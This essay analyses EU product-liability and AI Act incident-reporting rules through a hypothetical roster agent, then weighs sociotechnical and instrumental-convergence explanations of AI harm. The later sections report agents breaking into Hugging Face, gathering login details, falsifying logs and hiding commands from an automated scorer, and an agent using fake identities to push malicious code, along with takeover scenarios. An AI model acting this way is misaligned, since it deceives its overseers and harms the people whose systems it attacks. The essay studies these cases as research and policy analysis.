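The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, lets injured people claim compensation from manufacturers. The AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. In July 2026 the EU postponed parts of the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

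| Rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Covers products first sold or used from 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk uses such as managing workers | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act incident reports for high-risk systems | Formally applicable since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until the high-risk rules start |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Applicable since 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement a year later |

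The EU did not postpone the article on incident reports. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet.

### A roster agent

Suppose a software company starts selling a roster agent on 1 March 2027. A warehouse chain uses it for three years to assign 20,000 workers to shifts as cheaply as possible. The agent starts giving early shifts to people who finished late the day before because this saves money, though it always leaves them the legal minimum rest. In June 2028 the software company replaces the agent's language model.

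Over the three years, 520 workers develop a chronic sleep disorder. Suppose, generously, that researchers can establish that 400 would have done so anyway.

| Workers | Number | Cases expected without the agent | Actual cases | Share of cases due to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst rosters | 2,000 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| Other rosters | 18,000 | 360 | 420 | 14% |
| All | 20,000 | 400 | 520 | 23% |

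The share is the number of extra cases divided by the number of actual cases, so it exceeds half only if the agent more than doubles the risk. It may be too low if the agent also brought forward illnesses that would have occurred later anyway.

### Is the agent defective?

The directive counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. The company is therefore a manufacturer, and the warehouse chain would have been one if it had built the agent for its own use.

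A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software they still control, for example through updates. The company therefore probably couldn't escape liability by arguing that the agent learned the behaviour after it was sold.

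It could also argue that scientific knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough to reveal the defect. Some countries may remove this defence, and it looks weak here anyway, since researchers have long linked shift work to poor sleep.

The harder question is whether the agent was defective, since it produced lawful rosters at low cost, as the chain wanted. A worker would have to persuade the court that people are entitled to expect roster software to protect their sleep. If she succeeded, the chain's part in the harm would not reduce what the software company owed her.

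### Proving the causal link

The worker has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical material in an understandable form.

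The court may also presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove:

- It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes either or both if proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the worker shows that what she can't prove is likely.

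The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Workers also can't establish a defect by showing a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties until December 2027, when those duties start to apply.

The directive doesn't define "likely". If courts take it to mean more than 50 per cent, statistics alone could support all 100 claims from workers with the worst rosters, although the agent caused only 60 of those illnesses. None of the other 420 claims could succeed on statistics alone, even though the agent caused 60 of those illnesses too.

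The presumption about typical damage could help those 420, since a sleep disorder is arguably typical of bad rosters. The company would reply that the agent caused only 14 per cent of cases like theirs. National courts will have to decide whether a group average can defeat an individual's claim.

### Losses outside the law

The directive covers death, personal injury and medically recognised psychological damage. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and damage to data that is not used for work at all. Financial losses count only if they follow from such damage.

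| Loss | Can the person or firm claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A sleep disorder and the wages lost because of it | Yes, with proof |
| Treatment costs paid by a health insurer | Possibly, if the insurer has taken over the worker's claim |
| Tiredness without a recognised injury | Probably not |
| Lower pay because the agent assigned fewer hours | No |
| The chain's extra spending on sick leave | No |
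| Fewer volunteers in a town where everyone works irregular shifts | No |

Tenants or drivers who overpay because of pricing software would fall outside the directive for the same reason. They may still be able to bring claims based on contract or negligence, which the directive leaves to national law, or on competition law, as American tenants did over RealPage.

### When claims expire

A worker has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about all three of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. This helps people whose harm emerges slowly. If she falls ill in 2029 but learns of the defect and the company only from a study in January 2032, she has until January 2035.

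A ten-year limit also applies, starting when the product goes on sale or into use, not when the injury occurs. If that date is 1 March 2027, the limit falls on 1 March 2037. Somebody hired a month before the chain stops using the agent therefore has only about seven years. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, so the model replacement in June 2028 might extend the limit to 2038. But where safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee it. A company that planned for new models from the start could argue that the replacement wasn't substantial and that the 2037 limit still applies.

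The limit extends to 25 years, in this case until 1 March 2052, if a person couldn't sue within ten because a personal injury was slow to appear. This would help a worker whose heart disease first shows in 2040. It probably wouldn't help one who was diagnosed in 2029 but learned the cause from a study in 2038, because the injury itself wasn't slow to appear. Cumulative harm often resembles the second case, with the illness known long before there is statistical evidence of its cause.

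### Would anyone have to report it?

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider (the company that sells the system under its name) must report an incident immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider or the firm using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or for certain breaches of EU law that spread across several countries.

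According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), under the European Commission's draft guidance (2025) an AI output can count as a cause of harm even if the harm came through a later human decision, such as a doctor relying on the AI's wrong analysis of a scan. A manager's approval of each roster therefore wouldn't remove the causal link. The draft also counts chronic disease and serious psychological conditions as serious harm to health.

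But the roster agent might never fall under these rules. Although the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists tools for managing workers as high-risk, the company started selling this one nine months before the high-risk rules begin. So the Act will apply only if the agent's design changes significantly. Replacing its model might count as such a change. If it doesn't, the company never has to report. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but that is five months after this agent's last roster.

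If the replacement does count, the study would meet the "reasonable likelihood" standard, which is lower than a court would probably require. Before the study, however, the company has the rosters, the chain has the sick-leave records and doctors have the diagnoses, so nobody can see the link and the 15 days don't start. The Act separately requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for this by September 2027. If the template required statistics on workers' health, providers would at least have to look for this kind of harm.

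The rule on fundamental rights may suit cumulative harm better. Freshfields explain that, under the draft guidance, serious breaches that affect many people should be reported, but isolated or minor ones are excluded. If the agent gave the worst shifts mainly to one ethnic group, the pattern across thousands of rosters would be the evidence of a breach.

### The code for general-purpose models

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, because a problem in one model can spread through many products. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet these duties. It singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Slow damage to workers' health is not one of them, though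 developers must also consider other risks to public health.

Developers that sign the code agree to look for serious incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to let users and other companies report them. A first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Reports must include the chain of events, the model's role and an analysis of the root cause.

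The code also requires each developer to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks its systemic risks, and to give those people the information they need. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) treats this division of responsibility as the part that most needs clarifying. The division could matter in practice, since different people at OpenAI held different pieces of the evidence before the Hugging Face intrusion.

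Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, says that OpenAI reported that incident to the EU's AI Office but argues that future incidents may not be reportable. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had occurred and how their safety practices had changed. Investigators of a break-in can start from a date, a victim and server records.

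The roster agent offers none of these, and its model's developer could reasonably blame the instruction to minimise costs. But if five companies build roster agents on the same model and all five agents learn the same habit, the model's developer may be the only one able to notice the common cause, because each company sees only its own customers. Latham & Watkins point out that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, so the developer may or may not have to report such a pattern.

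### Mixed causes and missing records

The calculation so far assumes that the agent was the only thing that changed. Suppose the chain also introduced software that tracks how fast people work. If a worker would have stayed healthy had either program been absent, both are causes of her illness. If either program alone would have made her ill, the usual test fails for both, because removing just one would have made no difference. Courts can deal with this, but they first need to know what each program did.

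Replacing the model makes that harder to find out. The first model ran for 15 months and the second for 21, and both could have contributed to an illness diagnosed in 2029. The worker may not need to separate their effects, since the company is liable for a defective component that it built into its agent. The distinction matters more if the company wants to recover money from a model's developer, or if an expert wants to rerun old rosters on a model that no longer exists.

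Logs may be deleted even sooner. The AI Act generally requires automatically generated logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. If the company keeps them only that long, even a request made on the agent's last day might yield records for only 6 of its 36 months. A court can order the company to disclose only evidence it still has. If the company lawfully deleted its logs years earlier, it hasn't clearly failed to disclose anything, so the worker would have to rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases.

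People also change their behaviour in ways that hide the harm, which can make a strong legal claim look weak. Workers who sleep badly may swap shifts or resign. If half of the 100 ill workers with the worst rosters left before they were diagnosed, the chain's records would contain 50 cases against an expected 40. The share of cases apparently due to the agent would fall from 60 to 20 per cent.

### Identifiers, logs and shared liability

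In their 2023 white paper, Shavit and colleagues suggested giving each running agent a unique identifier, like a company's registration number, that leads to the person or firm accountable for it. If every roster carried an identifier linked to the model version and the objective in use at the time, a worker could find out years later which software had set her shifts, but the identifier wouldn't show that the shifts had made her ill.

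Identifiers could also let companies or governments track what people do with their agents, so Shavit and colleagues proposed keeping them optional in many settings. This privacy concern is strong for a personal assistant that books its owner's medical appointments, but weaker for a roster agent, whose identifier would reveal the employer and the software but nothing private about the worker.

Keeping logs for longer would preserve evidence for more of the ten years in which claims can be brought. Storage need not be the main obstacle, since one entry a day for each of 20,000 workers comes to about 22 million entries over three years, or 22 gigabytes at a thousand characters each. Keeping the agent's full reasoning could take a thousand times as much space, and keeping old models in working order would probably cost even more.

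Privacy is the more serious objection to long retention. Ten years of rosters could reveal who was pregnant, often ill or caring for a relative, and European data-protection law restricts keeping personal data longer than necessary. A reasonable compromise might be to keep each shift, model version and objective for ten years, with codes instead of names, and delete the rest much sooner. An independent body could hold the key to the codes. The AI Office can already order companies under its supervision to retain data, but this helps only if it suspects a problem before the data are deleted.

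Shared liability would help workers who can't tell which of several firms harmed them. The directive already lets a worker recover her full loss from any one of the firms liable for the same damage, and the firms then divide the cost among themselves. But she must first show that the firm she sues is liable. Lawmakers could go further and make each firm pay in proportion to the probability that its product caused the illness. The roster company would then pay each ill worker with the worst rosters 60 per cent of her loss, and each of the other ill workers 14 per cent. If every illness cost the same, the company's total bill would equal the cost of the 120 illnesses that the agent caused.

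The company would then pay for as much harm as the agent caused, but the 120 workers whom the agent made ill would receive only part of their losses, and 400 others would receive money for illnesses it didn't cause. Firms would also face large bills based on estimates that could be wrong, and might pass on the cost of insurance. Small suppliers could be especially exposed. The directive already lets a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small software maker whose component it uses, and a wider rule would probably need to keep this protection.

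## Where the two explanations agree and disagree across the cases

This table compares the empirical cases on the points that matter most to the sociotechnical account and the instrumental-convergence argument. A dash marks a simulation or laboratory test, which researchers watched from the start and could run again.

| Case | Persistent goal? | Did a long horizon matter? | Error or competence? | Resources gained | Who bore the harm | Can people undo it? | Time to notice |
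|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated recommenders | Yes | Yes | Competence | None | Simulated users | – | – |
| Model writing its own tests | For two steps | Yes | Competence | None | Nobody | – | – |
| Chatbot trained on user ratings | No | No | Competence | None | Simulated users | – | – |
| Simulated pricing programs | Yes | Yes | Competence | Profit | Simulated buyers | – | – |
| German petrol stations | Probably | Unknown | Competence | Profit for owners | Drivers | Future prices only | Years |
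| RealPage (as alleged) | Yes | Not needed | Competence | Data that landlords supplied | Tenants | Partly, through settlements | About 4 years |
| Simulated businesses, early 2025 | Often not | Unknown | Error | Few | Mostly the business itself | – | – |
| Simulated businesses, 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Mostly competence | Money, as instructed | Simulated customers, suppliers and rivals | – | – |
| Hugging Face | Yes, for days | Unknown | Agents' competence, OpenAI's errors | Login details, control of servers | Mainly Hugging Face | Access yes, copied data no | 2 days (Hugging Face), 9 days (OpenAI) |

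The RealPage figure runs from October 2018, the start of the period covered by the tenants' settlement, to a 2022 investigation of rent-setting software that Chan and colleagues cite. Both Hugging Face figures start on the day agents began running commands on the company's servers. One ends when the company locked them out, and the other when OpenAI learned that its agents were involved. The break-in came to light much sooner than the alleged overcharging, probably because intruders leave traces on a server, and a rent bill doesn't show tenants how their rent was set.

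No case in the table shows all three links of the claim. A long planning horizon mattered in three laboratory cases. In one real incident, agents gained resources that nobody had asked them to seek. People suffered slow harm in two markets, but the software had no need to plan ahead in one, and nobody knows whether it did in the other.

### What both accounts accept

Neither explanation requires the AI system to be malicious. Kasirzadeh describes the best-known thought experiment about instrumental convergence, in which a superintelligent system told to make paperclips destroys humanity because doing so helps it make more of them. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, attributes the Hugging Face agents' conduct to inadequate scoring and detection, and sees no evidence of malicious intentions.

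Both accounts also allow that a system that performs better can do more damage. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish "harms from misdirected competence" from "harms from incompetence" in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. Most rows of the table describe harms of the first kind. Chan and colleagues cite research in which larger models or longer training led to abrupt increases in reward hacking, because more capable models were better at finding loopholes.

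The damage grows because the objective leaves out the cost to others. Suppose a firm's software aims only to maximise profit and can choose between a plan that earns €100 and harms nobody and one that earns €110 but costs the neighbours €50. It chooses the €110 plan. A more capable program might also find a plan that earns €115 but costs the neighbours €200, and it would choose that one. Better searching never lowers the firm's profit, but nothing in the objective limits the neighbours' losses.

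The accounts even share some premises. Thorstad sets out the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-step version of the power-seeking argument. One step is that people will have strong incentives to build powerful agents, and another is that misaligned agents will be easier to build than aligned ones but still look attractive to deploy. Both steps are partly about markets and institutions. Chan and colleagues include the pursuit of money and power among the possible harms of more agentic systems.

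### Cause, pace, evidence and remedy

The accounts disagree most sharply over what causes the harm, and the Hugging Face incident has become the main example. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says the main problem was that OpenAI neglected basic engineering that could have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of autonomous models benefits the company by shifting responsibility away from it and making its product look powerful.

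Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, focuses on the agents. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She bases this on its scale, the cooperation between agents, their deceptiveness, and the ambition and length of their plans. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls it the clearest warning shot so far.

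Khlaaf's explanation is stronger on prevention than on motive, because a missing barrier explains how the agents reached Hugging Face but not why hundreds of them tried to. Cotra describes important changes in behaviour, but her "halfway" gives no scale for measuring the distance that remains. She does make a testable forecast that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside an AI company.

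Her scenario also shows that the two accounts can't be separated by whether the harm is gradual or decisive. The hidden agents would recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while staff handed over more and more work, so a takeover driven by the agents' own goals could be slow. Conversely, Kasirzadeh's accumulative route begins with social damage and ends in a sudden collapse.

The two sides also look for different evidence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold but poorly supported claims. They urge researchers to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society now. That is good advice for studying rents or hiring, where researchers can measure outcomes. But they searched for papers in September 2024, so their review can't count against evidence from 2026.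 Records of past harm are also a poor guide to what more capable agents will do for the first time.

A shorter planning horizon is a suitable remedy for the pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues simulated, while limits on private data suit the RealPage case.

Both sides favour legal controls. Cohen and colleagues, who worry about agents seizing control, aim these at an agent's planning and capability, and want governments to ban some agents outright. Chan and colleagues discuss a regulator that would approve algorithms before use, as the American drug regulator approves medicines, and limits on computing power that would slow the development of more agentic systems. They also want more public control over AI companies and their data.

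### Harm from software that does not plan

RealPage is the hardest case for instrumental convergence to explain because, if the allegations are right, its software did not need to plan ahead or seek anything for itself.

A defender could fairly reply that the thesis concerns capable agents and was never meant to explain every harm from software. But then the thesis does little to explain the best-documented slow harms to people.

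Another reply treats the landlords as the agents, since they pursue money, a standard example of a convergent instrumental goal. But economists can explain why sellers coordinate on high prices without assuming anything about agents with very different final goals. The instrumental convergence thesis would add more to the explanation if rent-setting software began obtaining competitors' records that no landlord had supplied.

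### Agents that seek access nobody asked for

The hardest cases for the sociotechnical account are agents that break into systems or deceive people without being told to. In an early commentary, *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, ndurner reports the researcher Herbie Bradley's view that the Hugging Face incident was reward hacking, which does not imply instrumental convergence. ndurner adds that the agents showed no sign of gathering resources.

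Later findings contradict that last point. Besides collecting login details and gaining control of servers, the agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found disguised commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. In every case they saw where an agent gave its reasons, the stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

The commentary also repeats a popular description of the agents as "means-misaligned, not ends-misaligned", meaning that they pursued the goal they had, but by forbidden means. This distinction counts against the idea that the agents had a secret ambition, but not against instrumental convergence, which is a claim about means.

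According to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), an agent in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute invented several identities and used them to try to get the real person maintaining a public software project to approve malicious code. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

The institute's own decisions contributed. Scientific American reports that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safety filters, that some of its prompts contained mistakes, and that it had no system built to monitor the tests live. After reading the prompt, Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules, as a genie would, without breaking any.

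But loopholes explain only why the conduct was possible. Impossible tasks played a large part at Hugging Face, but they can't explain all such behaviour, because in some runs agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. The evidence is narrow. These were all hacking tests, and Scientific American attributes 17 of the actions it counts to the model Mythos 5 and only two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

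A defender of the sociotechnical account can trace the agents' habits back to people. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that the behaviour researchers call misaligned is normal in human dealings, and that language models learn it from human writing. People have long tricked strangers into granting them access. Companies also choose what to reward in training, and OpenAI had rewarded some of the conduct that later caused trouble.

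This reply is plausible, but it risks making the account impossible to test. If human writing and training rewards both count as social causes, nothing an agent does could be evidence against it. A fairer test would start with two copies of a model trained on the same text. Researchers would reward one copy for results however it got them, and the other only for results obtained within the rules. If only the first copy then sought forbidden access, the developer's choice of rewards would explain most of the problem. If both copies sought it across many unrelated tasks, that would support instrumental convergence.

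Another criticism, made in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), is that instrumental-convergence scenarios usually involve an agent with a single overriding goal, whereas flexible intelligence depends on many values triggered by different situations. The paper adds that language models learn from texts expressing a wide variety of human aims.

The Hugging Face agents give some support to both explanations. They helped one another in ways that hurt their own tasks, which a single-minded test-taker wouldn't do. But *How on earth did OpenAI train a model* describes them as extraordinarily narrow, apparently certain that their grader cared only about success even when the task was impossible. Most of those that recognised the attack as unethical took part anyway, so having several values evidently did not restrain them much.

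### Can institutions be optimisers too?

Some writers try to join the two explanations by applying the same ideas to AI systems and institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use "alignment" to mean how far any system, such as a program, a market or a state, satisfies what people want. They argue that where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may follow those rewards more effectively than people did.

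An institution can favour a harmful practice even if nobody plans it. Suppose firms using a harmful pricing program grow by 10 per cent a year and all other firms grow by 2 per cent. If the program's users start with a tenth of the market, they will have half of it after about 29 years. This can happen even if the program plans only one day ahead and no manager intends the result. Krueger and colleagues' outer loop similarly produced far-sighted behaviour by copying the most successful of many short-sighted learners.

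This is probably the best argument for combining the accounts, because researchers could measure the mechanism. They could check whether firms using the program grow faster, and whether the practice spreads more slowly where competition is weaker. But the comparison works better for competing firms than for a whole government or economy. A state contains courts, ministries and voters with conflicting aims, so the objection to imagining an AI system as a single optimiser applies at least as strongly to it.

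*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) offers a more detailed framework, in which misalignment can come from a system's objectives, from unequal information, or from the choice of principals, meaning the people whose interests count. For example, a system can serve shareholders well while harming everyone else it affects.

In these terms, RealPage's alleged problem was largely the choice of principals. The software served landlords, so making it more faithful to its users could have made things worse for tenants. The Hugging Face agents acted against even their developer's wishes, and OpenAI calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. More faithful agents would have helped in that case. The framework is useful because it points to different remedies for the two cases.

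*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that aligning AI with human values requires aligning the economic system with them first. It warns that AI trained in an economy devoted to endless growth could learn to pursue it. Economic pressure influences what companies build, but the claim that the economy must be aligned first seems too strong. OpenAI's preliminary tests suggest that different instructions and software could make attacks like the one on Hugging Face far rarer without changing the economy.

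*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that an intermediary could represent thousands of users and pay an AI company according to how much its assistant improves their lives, as judged by the users' own values. This would give the company a better reason to care about users than subscriptions or viewing time do. But it would also create a new measure to optimize, and an assistant rewarded for satisfying users' values might score higher by changing those values, much as Carroll and colleagues' long-horizon recommender changed tastes. The intermediary would at least need a record of what users wanted before they began using the assistant.

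*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) borrows an idea from economics that good institutions change people's incentives without changing what they want. Property rights, for example, make theft less worthwhile than trade. The paper proposes treating the parts of an AI system in the same way.

The Hugging Face incident shows why penalties alone might fail. Suppose cheating on a task earns 10 points if it goes unnoticed and nothing if the scorer detects it, and the two are equally likely. Cheating then earns 5 points on average. An agent with an impossible task can expect no points from honest work, so it has nothing to lose by cheating. If reporting the broken task earned 6 points, the agent would expect to earn more by reporting than by cheating. OpenAI plans to reward models for such reports, but this will work only if training makes agents respond to the reward in new situations.

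### Does joining the accounts hide a disagreement about priorities?

Kasirzadeh argues that her accumulative route can reconcile seemingly incompatible views of AI risk, because ordinary social harms could build up to a catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also rejects a sharp division between catastrophic harms and other harms.

Jha and colleagues think that shared language can hide conflicts. They find that people use "alignment" for three different ideals, which are doing tasks reliably, avoiding harm to society, and preventing AI systems from taking control. Work on one can interfere with another. For instance, reducing the false statements a model makes would help limit misinformation, but unless developers add other safeguards, people worried about a takeover might object that it makes a potentially dangerous model more competent.

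Limited money and attention create another conflict. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the "distraction argument" that concern about unlikely catastrophes draws resources away from people AI is already harming. It also describes the opposing complaint that calls for justice are often too vague to guide engineers. In its summary, AI safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while AI ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

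Suppose a regulator can fund only one of two programmes. The first would certainly prevent 1,000 units of harm to tenants. The second would reduce by 1 in 10,000 the chance of a disaster that causes 50 million units of harm, which would prevent 5,000 units on average. Someone who thinks the reduction is only 1 in 100,000 would expect the second programme to prevent just 500 units, and would choose to help the tenants. Better evidence could in principle settle that dispute, but it would not settle a dispute with someone who accepts the 5,000 figure and thinks the regulator owes more to people already suffering harm.

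Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, tried to measure how the AI ethics and AI safety research communities deal with such tensions. They collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and had a language model rate how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined both fields' concerns.

| Approach to the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement | 95.4% |
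| Coexistence without much exchange | 72 papers |
| "Critical bridging", which looks for common ground and states disagreements openly | 59 papers |
| Open confrontation | 32 papers |

The 95.4 per cent figure probably overstates the hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a refusal to engage with the other side, but they give their lowest rating to any paper that never mentions that side. A technical paper on measuring bias in face recognition may have no reason to discuss AI takeover.

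They recommend working together on shared problems, such as transparency and weak governance, and do not claim that the communities can or should merge their values. This narrower aim seems right, because the objection about priorities applies strongly to a single ranking of harms but much less to shared investigations. But a shared problem can still require different work. Reading agents' messages could have exposed the plan to attack Hugging Face, while finding out whether tenants overpaid required years of rent data.
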